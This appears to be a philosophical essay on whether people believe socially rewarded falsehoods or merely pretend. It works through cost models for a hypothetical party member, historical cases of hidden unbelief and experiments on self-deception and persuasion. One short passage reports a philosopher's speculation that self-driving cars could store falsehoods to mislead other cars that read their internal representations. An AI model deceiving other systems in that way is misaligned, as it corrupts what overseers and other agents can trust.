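If Ruth falsely believes p, she loses 50 units on each decision she bases on it, or 100 units over two decisions and 1,000 over twenty. She loses about 400 units by keeping up a pretence on a hundred occasions, which is more than she loses if the false belief misleads her twice, but less than half of what she loses if it misleads her twenty times. She loses only 6 units by telling a single lie, which is less than she loses from a false belief that leads to even one bad decision.

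Simler's point about length concerns n and e, his point about scrutiny concerns d and L, and his point about action concerns m and s. The model leaves out conflict with other beliefs. Ruth has read some of the evidence against p, so to believe p she would have to forget that evidence or explain it away. Over a hundred occasions and two decisions, believing p saves her 317 units, so converting is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than that.

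The number m should include only decisions in which a believer would act differently from a pretender, and these are mostly decisions that nobody else sees. Suppose the branch expects every loyal member to pay 50 dollars towards a recount. Ruth has to pay whether she believes p or only pretends to, so this loss doesn't help us choose between the two.

The model also overestimates the effort of pretending, because a pretender can stop once someone has exposed her. Allowing for this lowers the average effort over a hundred occasions from 100 units to about 63.

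The results depend much more on e and d, which nobody has measured for a pretence like Ruth's. If each occasion took a tenth of a unit of effort and carried a one-in-ten-thousand risk, she would lose about 15 units over a hundred occasions, which is less than she would lose from one bad decision. With the same figures, she would lose 723 units over the 5,200 professions she makes in five years. The loss from a short pretence is therefore small on almost any assumptions, but the loss from a long one can range from small to ruinous.

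Ruth also has to compare both losses with the reward. If standing in the branch is worth 80 units to her, she would lose more than she gained from either a hundred occasions of pretence or two bad decisions, so she would do better to stay silent.

### Whether belief earns more than words

Simler illustrates the rewards and penalties for belief with a story from the economist Russ Roberts. When a colleague of Roberts argued at a picnic that minimum wage laws could do harm, the other guests edged away from him on the blanket. But they were reacting to what he said, and would presumably have done the same if he had only been playing devil's advocate convincingly. Since we normally take people to believe what they assert, we can't tell from everyday stories like this one whether people care about the belief or the words.

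According to Funkhouser, a group has reason to care what its members believe, and not only what they do, because beliefs help people predict conduct they haven't yet seen. An employer who hasn't seen a candidate's work likes her to believe in her own competence. Similarly, Ruth may deliver leaflets every weekend, but the other members can't tell from that what she will do if a court fines the branch or a newspaper mocks it. This is a good explanation for groups that will depend on their members later, but a weaker one for a regime that only wants a slogan in every shop window.

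The premise about observers is harder to defend. Nobody can observe a belief, as Hear This Idea notes, whereas a peahen can see a peacock's tail. Funkhouser accepts that anyone can assert a sentence, just as anyone can put on a necklace, so he relies on observers who don't take words at face value. He also thinks people will probably use beliefs as signals only when they have no easier or more credible method, such as lying or wearing a red hat. People detect lies from a speaker's manner little better than chance, so Ruth's best method may well be to lie.

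Suspicion of what people say does not by itself give her a reason to convert, because it hurts sincere speakers as much as pretenders. In the branch where nine in ten believers and six in ten non-believers say p, her saying it raises the probability that she believes it only from 0.5 to 0.6. If she came to believe p, the members would hear the same words and reach the same 0.6.

Belief gives Ruth an advantage only if something eventually distinguishes her from the pretenders. Suppose that leaks expose half of the pretenders over five years and never cast suspicion on a sincere member. The probability that a member who has said p for five years without exposure believes it is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. A convert can expect to reach that level of trust, but a pretender has only an even chance. So the second premise requires only a reasonable chance of leaks.

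Conversion may also be incomplete. McKay and colleagues recall the player queen in *Hamlet*, who vows so insistently never to remarry that she arouses suspicion. She may be a hypocrite, but a kinder observer might think she is trying to convince herself. If Ruth still has doubts and tries to suppress them by asserting p more loudly than anyone else, the others may take her for a liar.

Funkhouser extends his account to artificial systems. He imagines self-driving cars that share an operating system and can detect the representations behind each other's driving. Designers or learning algorithms might then shape what a car represents partly for the effect on other cars. If the other cars could read the representation itself, a car would have to store a falsehood to mislead them, because they could detect the truth behind a false message.

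### Priests and citizens who never converted

Jean Meslier was the parish priest of Étrépigny, a village in the French Ardennes, for forty years. When he died in 1729, he left a long manuscript addressed to his parishioners, in which he argued that there was no God and that all religions were false. He had said Mass, heard confessions and buried the dead without revealing his disbelief. If pretending were as hard as the argument requires, he should have been discovered or come to believe what he preached.

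In *Preachers Who Are Not Believers* (2010), Daniel Dennett and Linda LaScola describe confidential interviews with five Protestant ministers in the United States who were still working but no longer believed what their congregations thought they believed. The ministers had to think of their incomes and families, and some had made the job easier by, for example, treating the doctrines as poetry or metaphor.

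A defender of the argument can point out that a priest's pretence is unusually easy to keep up. The liturgy tells him what to say, and few parishioners would think to ask whether he means it. He may also find it unusually hard to make himself believe. Someone who lost his faith through years of studying the Bible can't easily forget what he learned, so Simler would expect him to pretend. Besides, Dennett and LaScola sought out ministers who did not believe, so they could not tell how many others had had similar doubts and then talked themselves back into their faith. Such people would be ordinary sincere clergy by the time anyone interviewed them.

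The ministers did suffer from their pretence. They described loneliness, because they could tell hardly anyone what they thought, and the effort of composing lies was a smaller part of the burden. We can include the loneliness in e, but it has little to do with the mental load that psychologists measure by timing answers.

The economist Timur Kuran studied pretence on a much larger scale. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. His best-known examples come from communist Eastern Europe, where many citizens publicly supported governments they privately disliked. The speed with which those governments fell in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including the opposition.

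A version of his model with ten people shows how this can happen. Each person will speak against the government once enough others have done so. One will speak whatever the others do, two need to hear two others first, and the next six need to hear three, four, five, six, seven and eight. The last will never speak. At first only one person speaks, because everybody else is waiting for at least two. If one of the two people waiting for two others becomes a little braver and needs only one, she speaks. That makes two speakers, so the other person who was waiting for two speaks as well, which makes three. This continues until nine of the ten have spoken, even though what they privately want has barely changed.

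If most of Kuran's citizens had come to believe in the government, a small push would not have produced such a collapse. The collapse is therefore strong evidence that large numbers of people can pretend for decades. These citizens had some advantages over Ruth. The authorities mainly demanded outward compliance, and citizens who complied looked like everyone else. Many could also speak freely at home.

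In Kuran's theory, people get some satisfaction from expressing what they really think, and they lose it when they falsify their views. He also argues that private opinion eventually changes, because people seldom hear a reason to doubt when everyone hides their doubts. A child who grows up in such a society may sincerely believe what her parents only professed. But she believes it because of what she has heard, and the fact that believing takes less effort than pretending may have nothing to do with it.

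These cases show that some people can bear sustained pretence for a long time, though it may still be a burden.

### What acting on a falsehood costs

Bryan Caplan calls it "rational irrationality" when people hold false beliefs that cost them little. He treats an unfounded belief as something people enjoy and pay for, and expects them to hold fewer such beliefs as the price rises. Suppose the result of the next election is worth 10,000 dollars to Ruth, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding it. If believing p leads her to vote for the wrong candidate, the mistake costs her a tenth of a cent on average. Caplan's voters may want comfort more than approval, but the kind of reward doesn't change m × s.

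It is also only Ruth's own share of the harm. If five million people hold the same socially adaptive but false belief and elect a worse government because of it, each of them suffers from the others' votes, even though each one's own belief did him almost no harm.

Simler goes further in *Crony Beliefs*, accusing his readers of having a crony belief about climate change, whichever side they take, unless they are radically uncertain. He argues that hardly anyone can do anything about the climate that will benefit them personally only if their belief is true, and concludes that all the reward must come from other people. But most of us will never do anything that depends on which river is the longest in the world, and we still believe what the atlas says because we have no reason to doubt it. If a belief has no practical consequences, being wrong does little harm, but it doesn't follow that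 anyone holds the belief to win approval.

Vaccine refusal is the obvious case in which a socially useful belief becomes harmful to the person who holds it. Funkhouser uses this example in an essay for Open for Debate, but concludes only that the losses from false belief should not exceed the social benefits. A single decision may be enough to make the losses greater. If someone who refuses a vaccine loses 1,000 units on average, pretending a hundred times would do much less harm, at 417 units. Some people seem to have reasoned this way. In July 2021 Priscilla Frase, a doctor in Missouri, said that patients had come to her hospital for the vaccine in disguise and begged the staff not to tell anyone.

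Those patients acted as the cost comparison predicts, because they kept their friends' approval and avoided the risk. But many people did refuse the vaccine. Funkhouser can reply that they misjudged the danger, that the expected loss was small for a young and healthy person, or that the tendency to believe what one's group believes benefits people on average but sometimes does them serious harm. If he allows all these replies, however, it is hard to say what pattern of refusal would count against his view.

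A person may also be unable to tell in advance how many decisions a belief will affect. If Ruth believes that officials faked an election, she has a reason to doubt what officials tell her about floods, medicines and her pension. A belief she adopted for use at branch meetings could then lead her to ignore an evacuation order. Someone who only pretends to believe the election was faked doesn't have this problem, because she draws no conclusions from a claim she thinks is false.

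Simler thinks that people limit the harm from crony beliefs by ignoring them when acting on them would be inconvenient. But this brings back some of the risks of pretence, because observers may notice that Ruth professes p and never acts on it. It is also unclear whether such a state is an ordinary belief. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo suggest that even lay people distinguish ordinary beliefs from beliefs held for social reasons.

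### Believing for a reward

The philosopher William Alston asked his readers whether they could start believing, just by deciding to, that the United States was still a colony of Great Britain. He thought they couldn't do it even for 500 million dollars. If belief is involuntary, it may seem that Ruth can't believe p in order to gain standing, however little she would lose by it.

But the argument holds even if Ruth can't believe at will. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to take holy water and have masses said, because belief would follow. Ruth can similarly influence her beliefs by choosing her pamphlets and her friends. She doesn't have to set out to change her mind, either. A person who notices, without thinking about it, that doubts bring cold looks may stop pursuing them. Alston's example is also extreme, since his readers have overwhelming evidence about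 the United States and none on the other side. Funkhouser accepts that reason limits what we can believe on the evidence we have, and expects people to need some rationalisation for a belief they hold as a signal. Ruth's branch gives her plenty of material for one.

Williams adds that groups cooperate in this. His essay for Open for Debate describes communities that reward people who do the hard work of justifying the favoured beliefs and shun those who challenge them. He rejects the older view that people deceive themselves mainly to protect their feelings. Social and emotional motives are difficult to tell apart in Ruth's case, because she would also find it comforting to think that her party really won. To separate them, one would have to compare people who care equally about the result but have friends with different opinions, and even then the friends might be supplying information as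 well as rewards.

Simler's evidence has a similar weakness. He lists confirmation bias, the many biases that flatter the believer, and people's habit of keeping beliefs after the evidence for them is gone. He compares his method to the way astronomers infer dark matter. The flattering biases do suggest that something besides accuracy shapes belief. But a person may keep a discredited belief because changing it takes work, even if nobody rewards her for keeping it. Simler says he has little confidence in his boldest claim, that social incentives are the root of all our biggest thinking errors.

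Porot and Mandelbaum press this point hardest in *Belief*, objecting that Funkhouser and Williams describe what beliefs are good for without saying how the mind produces them. Signalling can't explain all belief, since Ruth must already have accurate beliefs about which opinions her branch likes. It also has nothing to do with most of what people believe, such as that their trousers are too warm for the weather.

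Porot and Mandelbaum propose that people automatically believe whatever they take in, and that rejecting it afterwards takes effort. They cite decades of research in which simply repeating a statement made people more inclined to call it true. Repetition had some effect even on "The Earth is a perfect square". In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, volunteers read a crime report containing details marked as false. Those doing another task at the same time recommended longer prison sentences when the false details made the crime look worse, and shorter ones when they made it look milder.

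On this account Ruth may come to believe p because she hears it at every meeting, often when she is tired or busy with the minutes. No reward is necessary, except to bring her to the meetings. The theories make different predictions about a claim that members repeat constantly but don't care about, such as that the hall was once a chapel. Ruth should come to believe that claim as readily as p if only repetition matters, but less readily if rewards matter too.

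Porot and Mandelbaum describe a second mechanism, a "psychological immune system" that leads people to reject evidence against beliefs central to their sense of who they are. This could help the signalling theory. Once Ruth thinks of herself as the kind of person who knows that p, she may protect the belief without further reward.

Some of their criticisms go too far. They say that a religious leader who is secretly an atheist would be impossible on Williams's view, because he ties the role of belief to signalling. But Williams accepts that beliefs also serve as maps, and nothing in his account prevents a person from professing what she doesn't believe. They make a stronger objection when they say he assumes, without arguing for it, that people can believe only what they can rationalise. In their experience, people's evidence for their political or religious beliefs often amounts to "shut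 up". They allow that their theory and the social ones may be compatible, and that beliefs might well signal loyalty. So part of the fifth premise has a plausible mechanism, but it remains unclear how much the incentives explain.

Funkhouser notes that beliefs can also become signals when the right people come to hold them, or when people who already hold them display them more prominently. If doubters leave Ruth's branch and believers join it, the branch will fill with sincere believers even though the rewards haven't changed anyone's mind.

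### A cautious policy instead of a false belief

A walker hears a rustle in the grass, and there is a one in twenty chance that it is a snake. Stepping back is a loss of 1 unit and a bite would be a loss of 1,000, so staying where she is has an expected loss of 50 and she should step back. A false belief that there is a snake would make her do this, but so would an accurate estimate of the risk combined with a sensible fear of being bitten.

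McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, use this distinction to test claims that evolution has favoured false beliefs. They define a misbelief as any belief that is not correct in every detail. An adaptive misbelief must be more than a cautious policy of action, and it must be useful in itself. For example, some car mirrors make other cars look farther away than they are. The wider view helps the driver, but the distortion is only a by-product of it. They contrast this with an imaginary alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night to give its owner extra time. The clock's error is itself useful, but only until the owner works out what the clock is doing.

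McKay and Dennett consider a range of candidates and conclude that only positive illusions (people's tendency to think too well of themselves and their prospects) meet their standard. By that standard, Ruth's belief in p could easily be a by-product. If people benefit from trusting their neighbours because neighbours are usually right, that habit will still sometimes produce a false belief, just as the mirror produces a false distance.

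*Evolving beliefs*, McKay and Dennett's reply to commentators, reports that several of them, including Keith Frankish, Owen Flanagan and Vladimir Konečni, thought even positive illusions might be policies rather than beliefs. On this view, a boxer could fight as though he were going to win while privately thinking his chances were poor. *Evolving beliefs* also reports the opposite view, from Martie Haselton and David Buss and from Dominic Johnson, that a real false belief may produce the useful behaviour more effectively than a cautious policy. If both boxers in a match sincerely expect to win, at least one is wrong, but each can show his confidence honestly.

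Beliefs matter differently when other people are watching, because they may care what someone believes. A snake doesn't, so a policy serves the walker just as well as a belief. Ruth could also adopt a policy of speaking and acting as though p were true whenever a member might notice, and rely on her real opinion for everything else. This pretence would protect her from the bad decisions that a believer makes in private, but she would still have to keep up the act and risk exposure.

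## Whether believing a claim makes it more persuasive

Ruth may have another reason to believe p if she wants to recruit newcomers who haven't made up their minds about it. On von Hippel and Trivers's theory, she will convince more of them if she is convinced herself. The theory makes three predictions that experiments can test:

- People form more favourable beliefs when they expect to have to persuade somebody.
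- These beliefs make them more persuasive.
- Persuading others takes less effort for someone who believes the claim.

Most of the experiments are about people's confidence in their own abilities, because researchers can compare this confidence with a test score.

### Students who overrate themselves

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, studied 73 first-year students at two London universities. At the end of their first tutorial, the students privately predicted what mark each participant in their small group, including themselves, would get for the next assignment, and how the participants would rank. They earned a pound for every prediction that was exactly right. Almost none had known each other before arriving at university three weeks earlier.

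Lamba and Nityananda measured a student's self-deception by subtracting her real mark from the mark she predicted for herself, and her deception of others by subtracting her real mark from the median mark her peers predicted for her. Peers tended to overestimate students who overestimated themselves. After controlling for the real result, the correlation was 0.31 for marks and 0.42 for ranks. About six weeks later, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, although the peers' predictions of marks had become more accurate.

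Without that control, the correlation could have come from the arithmetic alone. Suppose every student predicts a mark of 60 for herself and for everyone else. If one student gets 50, she and her peers have all overestimated her mark by 10, and if another gets 70, they have all underestimated hers by 10. The two measures would be perfectly correlated, even though nobody's confidence had influenced anybody. Controlling for the real mark amounts to comparing students who got the same mark. Among these students, those who predicted higher marks for themselves also received higher predictions from their peers.

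The result held when Lamba and Nityananda controlled for sex, age, family income, university and group size. But a single mark is a poor measure of ability. A good student who had a bad week would get a lower mark than she predicted, and her peers may have overestimated her only because they had noticed she was good. Some groups may also have expected generous marking for everybody, though this can't explain the result for ranks. A fluent speaker might impress both herself and her listeners. The students didn't hear about the study until after the tutorial, so they had no special reason to persuade each other. Those who overrated themselves may simply have been wrong.

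### Confidence before an interview

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, used random assignment to avoid these problems. Their first experiment, in Munich, had 288 participants and went as follows:

1. Everyone took a ten-minute intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. The computer put them into anonymous groups of four.
2. Half of them, the contestants, learned that they could later earn 15 euros by convincing interviewers that they had scored among the top two in their group. The other half, who would be the interviewers, heard nothing about this yet.
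3. Everyone privately reported the probability that they were in the top two, and could earn money for accuracy.
4. Everyone saw a coloured ball that gave a clue to their result, and reported the probability again. People in the top two had a 75 per cent chance of seeing a black ball, and the rest had a 25 per cent chance.
5. Each contestant met four interviewers in turn and said one sentence, stating how likely it was that she was in the top two. The interviewers had a few seconds to look at her, and could earn money by judging her chances accurately.

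The researchers repeated the first three steps in a second experiment with 400 people. The table shows the result of each comparison. Confidence and ratings are percentage probabilities of being in the top two.

| What chance decided | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew about the interviews (first experiment) | Private confidence | 62.0 if they knew, 57.8 if not |
| Who knew about the interviews (second experiment) | Private confidence | 60.8 if they knew, 54.4 if not |
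| Which ball a contestant saw | Interviewers' ratings | 5.7 points higher after a black ball |
| When contestants learned of the interviews (second experiment) | Interview success | No sign that those who knew early did better |

The first two rows support the prediction that people become more confident when they expect to persuade somebody. Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so both groups were overconfident on average, but those who knew about the interviews were more overconfident. The difference in the first experiment was only just statistically significant, and would not have been significant if one very unconfident person had dropped out of the uninformed group. The second experiment provides stronger evidence because the difference was larger and much less likely to be due to chance.

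Like Brier's scoring rule, the payment method gave participants a reason to report their true beliefs. Each participant named the probability at which she would be indifferent between a lottery with that chance of winning 3 euros and a promise of 3 euros if she was in the top two. The computer then picked a probability at random. If it was higher than the one she had named, she got a lottery with that chance of winning 3 euros. Otherwise, she got the promise. Unlike Brier's rule, this method works even for people who dislike risk.

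But a small exaggeration cost a participant very little. If the computer was equally likely to pick any probability, someone who overstated her own by x reduced her chance of winning by x²/2. When x is 0.04, this is 0.0008, which is worth about a quarter of a cent with a prize of 3 euros. So the payments can't rule out that some contestants were already practising their sales pitch. Schwardmann and van der Weele did check for one other motive, and found no sign that contestants exaggerated in private to avoid looking inconsistent to the experimenter.

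They also looked for other motives. The effect seemed stronger among people who thought that confidence helps in an interview, as expected if they were preparing to persuade, but the evidence for this was weak. People who disliked lying did not inflate their confidence more than others. This counts somewhat against McKay and colleagues' suggestion that people deceive themselves to avoid the guilt of lying, although being reluctant to lie in a hypothetical business decision may not be the same as being reluctant to lie to someone's face.

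### Whether the confidence persuaded anyone

The coloured balls test the second prediction. Suppose that two contestants are both in the top two and each gives herself a 60 per cent chance of being there. One sees a black ball and the other sees a red one. By Bayes' rule, the first should raise her probability to

(0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.82,

and the second should lower hers to 0.33. They did equally well on the test, so if interviewers give the first a better rating, her confidence is probably the reason. Contestants said only the one sentence, so they could not tell the interviewers which ball they had seen.

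Schwardmann and van der Weele estimated that each extra point of private confidence raised a contestant's rating by about a third of a point. Part of the effect came from confident contestants claiming higher numbers. They also got better ratings than others who claimed the same number, presumably because of how they looked or sounded.

However, a contestant who becomes more confident after seeing a black ball is drawing a reasonable conclusion from good evidence, even if that evidence happens to be misleading, so she is not deceiving herself. The experiment shows that sincere confidence can persuade, but not that people can get the same benefit by talking themselves into confidence that their evidence does not support.

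Even if they can, the benefit may be small. Expecting an interview raised confidence by 4.2 points in the first experiment. If each point of confidence adds a third of a point to a contestant's rating, this would raise the rating by only about 1.4 points. The second experiment could have revealed such a benefit directly, because 100 contestants learned about the interviews before reporting their confidence and another 100 learned about them afterwards. Those who learned earlier did no better. But the two groups were about equally confident by the end of the interviews, so the contestants who learned later may have caught up before they had to persuade anyone. The experiments therefore show that expecting an interview raises confidence and that confidence improves ratings, but not that people did better in interviews because expecting them had made them overconfident.

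Schwardmann and van der Weele expected confidence to matter more to interviewers who knew how to spot a liar, so in a third of the sessions they gave the interviewers a three-minute lesson in lie detection. These interviewers did not seem to respond to confidence. But by chance, only 7 of the 48 contestants they met had seen a misleading ball, too few to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of ability.

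### Choosing which evidence to look at

Ruth might come to believe p by reading only the pamphlets that favour it. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who want to persuade choose their evidence in this way. About 600 Americans took a general-knowledge quiz online. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own score. The other half estimated their score first and learned about the essay only afterwards. Participants were paid for success at both tasks. Before either task, some could choose ten of their answers and learn whether they were right.

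People who had to write the essay chose questions of which they had answered 80 per cent correctly. They had also answered about 80 per cent of the whole quiz correctly, so their choice gave them a fair picture of how they had done. For people who had to make an accurate estimate, the figure for the chosen questions was 67 per cent, because they checked answers they were unsure of. A smaller laboratory version, with 100 students, found clearer evidence that people chose flattering questions. The students who had to persuade chose questions that made their score look about 12 percentage points better than it was.

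Those who wrote the essay first also gave higher estimates of their scores. In the online version, both groups underestimated their scores on average, by 0.6 of a question if they wrote the essay first and by 1.4 if they did not, so expecting to persuade brought the average estimate closer to the truth. But both groups overestimated their rank against others, and those who wrote the essay first overestimated it by more.

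Soldà and colleagues found weaker evidence that confidence made the essays more convincing. In the online version, reviewers guessed scores about half a question higher for people who wrote the essay first. When the researchers compared these guesses with the real scores, the difference in the reviewers' errors was no longer statistically significant. Reviewers also gave both groups' essays almost the same average rating for how convincing they were.

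In a further analysis that combined the online and laboratory results for people who chose their own feedback, confidence did improve the reviewers' guesses. This analysis assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing the writers' confidence, but it could have had other effects. For example, someone who has just tried to estimate her score honestly may be more cautious about boasting in an essay. Soldà and colleagues call this part of their evidence only suggestive in the abstract of the published version.

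In an earlier experiment, *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) examined persuasion about another person rather than about one's own ability. It measured both how participants handled information and how well they persuaded. Participants wrote about a man they had seen in a series of videos, and some had to present him as likeable or unlikeable. They could stop watching when they wanted, and tended to stop sooner if the early videos suited their purpose.

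### Arguing for an assigned side

Debating competitions come closer to Ruth's subject because the motions are often political and the debaters do not choose their side. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international competitions where the organisers assigned experienced debaters to a side at random. If the debaters had chosen their own sides, they might already have believed what they argued.

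Debaters came to think that facts favouring their side were more likely to be true, and became more confident in their position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments. They remained after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, and also when the researchers multiplied the payment for accuracy by ten, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as exaggeration that cost the debaters little. The findings also held when Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues reanalysed the data in several other ways, for example by allowing for differences between teams and for debaters' prior beliefs.

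So a person can come to believe a political claim because she has to argue for it, but it doesn't follow that she believes it in order to argue better. A debater preparing a speech for one side spends her time finding and rehearsing that side's arguments. She might change her mind because those are the arguments she remembers, just as Ruth might come to believe p because she hears it at every meeting.

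Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They paid some participants to write messages persuading people to support or oppose a position on a social issue, and paid other participants only to summarise the arguments on one side. If self-deception helps people persuade, the persuaders should change their minds more than the summarisers. If both groups change their minds equally, thinking about one side's arguments may be enough to explain the change. Zhang and Rand (2025) titled a later article *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*.

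Whether people bend their beliefs to suit their interests may also depend on details of the experiment. In 2015, Rafael Di Tella and colleagues reported that people thought worse of others when doing so gave them an excuse to take those people's money. Verrina (2025) ran a similar experiment with a larger sample in *Upset but (almost) correct* and did not find the effect. If anything, people's beliefs leaned the other way. This experiment was about excusing oneself rather than persuading others, so it doesn't contradict the studies of interviews and debates. But it is a reason to replicate those studies more, especially where the original effect was only just significant.

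### Sincere speakers and good liars

To find out whether Ruth would recruit more people if she believed p, we need to compare her with someone who tells the same story without believing it. The interviews in Munich allow a rough comparison, because most contestants claimed more confidence than they had. Based on the average relationship Schwardmann and van der Weele found, a contestant who privately gave herself a 40 per cent chance of being in the top two claimed about 69 per cent. One who gave herself 80 per cent claimed about 79, so she hardly had to exaggerate.

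Interviewers' ratings rose by just under 0.3 of a point for each extra point of private confidence, and by about the same amount for each extra point of confidence that the contestant claimed. This suggests that a contestant could have raised her rating by exaggerating more, without becoming more confident. Someone who was 20 points less confident could make up for it by claiming about 20 points more. This is only an estimate, because the researchers did not assign the claims at random and nobody can claim more than 100 per cent.

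Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, asked 100 students to record two short videos, one describing a real news story on the screen in front of them and one describing a story they had made up. The students earned 10 dollars if a viewer believed them. Viewers believed 56 per cent of the true videos and 52 per cent of the false ones. The students had expected 67 and 51 per cent, so on average they judged their lies about right but overestimated how convincing the truth would be.

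This difference of four percentage points is the nearest thing to a measure of what Ruth would gain by sounding sincere. It probably overstates how much belief alone helps a speaker, because the students who told the truth also had a real headline and photograph to describe, while the liars had to invent something. Someone who sincerely believes a false claim would have no such facts to draw on. On the other hand, viewers couldn't ask questions or check the story, and a liar might do worse if they could.

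In another experiment, students chose whether to lie or tell the truth in a video. They could earn 20 dollars for a lie or 10 for the truth, but only if a viewer believed them, and two thirds chose the truth. When other students were offered the same amounts whether or not anyone believed them, only about one in five chose the truth. A dislike of lying can't explain this difference, because the lie was the same in both cases. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia think that the students who had to persuade someone told the truth partly because they overestimated how convincing it would be.

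That choice lowered a student's expected earnings. Viewers had believed truthful earlier videos 56% of the time and deceptive ones 52% of the time, so a student could expect 0.56 × $10 = $5.60 for the truth and 0.52 × $20 = $10.40 for a lie. At the rates students had predicted for their own videos, they could expect $6.70 for the truth and $10.20 for a lie. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia suggest that a dislike of risk and a moderate dislike of lying account for the rest.

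Ruth could make a similar mistake. If she thinks newcomers will see through her, she may avoid lying to them, or even start to believe p, even though they would have believed a lie nearly as often as a sincere claim. A theory that people unconsciously weigh the benefits of belief has to allow for such errors. Evolution might have shaped the tendency in conditions where liars were easier to catch, but we can't learn that from the experiments.

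Confident people also gain socially in ways that go beyond a single act of persuasion. Soldà and colleagues cite experiments by Cameron Anderson and others in which overconfident people won higher status in groups, and a study of 894 schoolboys in which those who overrated their sporting ability became more popular over time. A boy who only pretended to be sure of himself might have gained as much. Some research on advisers suggests that such pretence is common. The advisers expressed more confidence than people deciding privately, even after clients had penalised them for it, and the researchers attributed this to deliberate self-promotion rather than self-deception.

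### Whether belief makes persuasion easier

The experiments on interviews and essays provide little evidence about the third prediction. Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants had to say one sentence with a number in it, which is hardly more work for a liar than for anyone else. Writing an essay demands more of a liar, but Soldà and colleagues compared the writers' beliefs with the reviewers' responses and did not examine how hard the writers found the task.

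One could test the prediction by giving believers and liars the same hour-long sales job, with questions from suspicious customers, and adding a second task such as remembering a list of prices. If belief saves effort, the second task should hurt the liars' selling more than the believers'. But in the reaction-time experiments, added load slowed truthful answers more than lies, so the sales test might not show this.

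Believing a claim can also make it harder to persuade others, because a seller who has deceived himself about his car's faults can't prepare answers to questions about them.

### From ability to politics

Confidence in one's own ability fits the theory unusually well. A contestant has just taken the test and the interviewer hasn't seen her answers, so she probably knows more than he does about how well she did. In Munich, people with higher scores were more confident. An interviewer who gives some weight to a contestant's confidence is therefore using evidence, and an overconfident contestant can take advantage of him.

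Ruth has no such private knowledge of the election. A newcomer who sees that she is sure of p learns something about Ruth, but he learns about the election only if he thinks she has reliable information about it. He might if she says she was at the count. If she is only repeating what everyone at the branch says, her conviction should add little to theirs. Conviction may still persuade people when it is poor evidence, and preachers and political speakers may depend on this. But we can't infer how much conviction helps them from ratings of people who have taken an intelligence test.

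The older members of the branch want to know what Ruth thinks, whereas the interviewers in Munich earned money for judging how well a contestant had done. Researchers could instead pay interviewers to guess each contestant's private confidence. They could use the coloured balls to make some contestants confident and others doubtful, and ask them all to claim 90 per cent. If interviewers could hardly tell the two groups apart, Ruth would gain little in a short conversation by believing p, although her sister could still reveal later that Ruth didn't believe it.

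## When words and actions disagree

At every meeting, Ruth tells the other members that officials rigged the last election. At the next election, she posts her ballot to the same officials and thinks no more about it. Someone who believed they had rigged the last one would more likely have voted in person or spent the night watching the count. Ruth's words suggest that she believes the claim but her conduct suggests that she doesn't, so the other members have to decide which to trust. She may be lying, but there are several other possible explanations.

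### Acts that would be foolish for a non-believer

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people who learn from others need some protection against speakers who don't believe what they say. A man might call a wild mushroom safe because he wants to poison a rival, but if he eats one himself, he almost certainly thinks it is safe. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They would be foolish for anyone who did not hold the belief, but a believer need not lose anything by them, and the man who trusts the mushroom gains a meal.

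*The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* (Henrich, 2007) applies the idea to fasting, sacrifice and martyrdom. If people more readily adopt a faith from someone who has made sacrifices for it, faiths whose leaders make sacrifices should spread. Henrich tested his predictions against existing historical and cross-cultural data, which can show that sacrifice and commitment are correlated but not which causes the other.

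Experiments with children come closer to showing causation. James Bryan and Nancy Walbek had children watch someone win prizes in a game and then either share them or keep them, while urging either generosity or greed. How much the children later gave away depended mainly on what the person had done, and hardly on what the person had said. Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester found that American adults who remembered their parents acting on their religion were more likely to believe in God, even after allowing for how much religious teaching they had received. But believers may remember their parents as more devout than their parents really were.

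These studies measure whether observers come to share a belief, but the members of Ruth's branch want to know whether she holds it. Bayes' rule supports Henrich's idea that an extraordinary act is strong evidence of belief, but it also shows that the lack of such an act is hardly any evidence against it. Suppose a member has heard her say p and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she believes it. If she then puts 5,000 dollars of her savings into a legal challenge, which one in ten believers would do but only one in two hundred non-believers, his probability should rise to 0.97. If she keeps her money, it should fall only to 0.58, because most believers would have kept theirs too.

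To be good evidence of belief, an act must also be one that would be foolish for a non-believer. Members learn less about a donor's beliefs from a gift that wins the donor standing, as with the recount fund, because a non-believer might give for the standing alone.

### When people go by the words

People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone they love, often a husband or wife. Many keep living with the supposed impostor and make no effort to find the missing person. Some philosophers conclude that the delusion is not a belief, or not an ordinary one, because it doesn't guide action and feeling as beliefs do.

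Other people seem to disagree. In five studies reported in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (2014), Rose, Buckwalter and Turri found that people without philosophical training overwhelmingly regarded such delusions as beliefs. In a later project, 5,788 people in 22 countries, working in 17 languages, read one of two stories about a married couple. The deluded spouse's behaviour fitted the delusion in one version but not in the other. People still attributed the belief when the behaviour did not fit.

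According to the larger project, observers consider evidence in a fixed order. They start with what a person has asserted. If she seems sincere, they disregard the rest of her conduct. They turn to conduct only if she has said nothing or they can't tell whether she is sincere.

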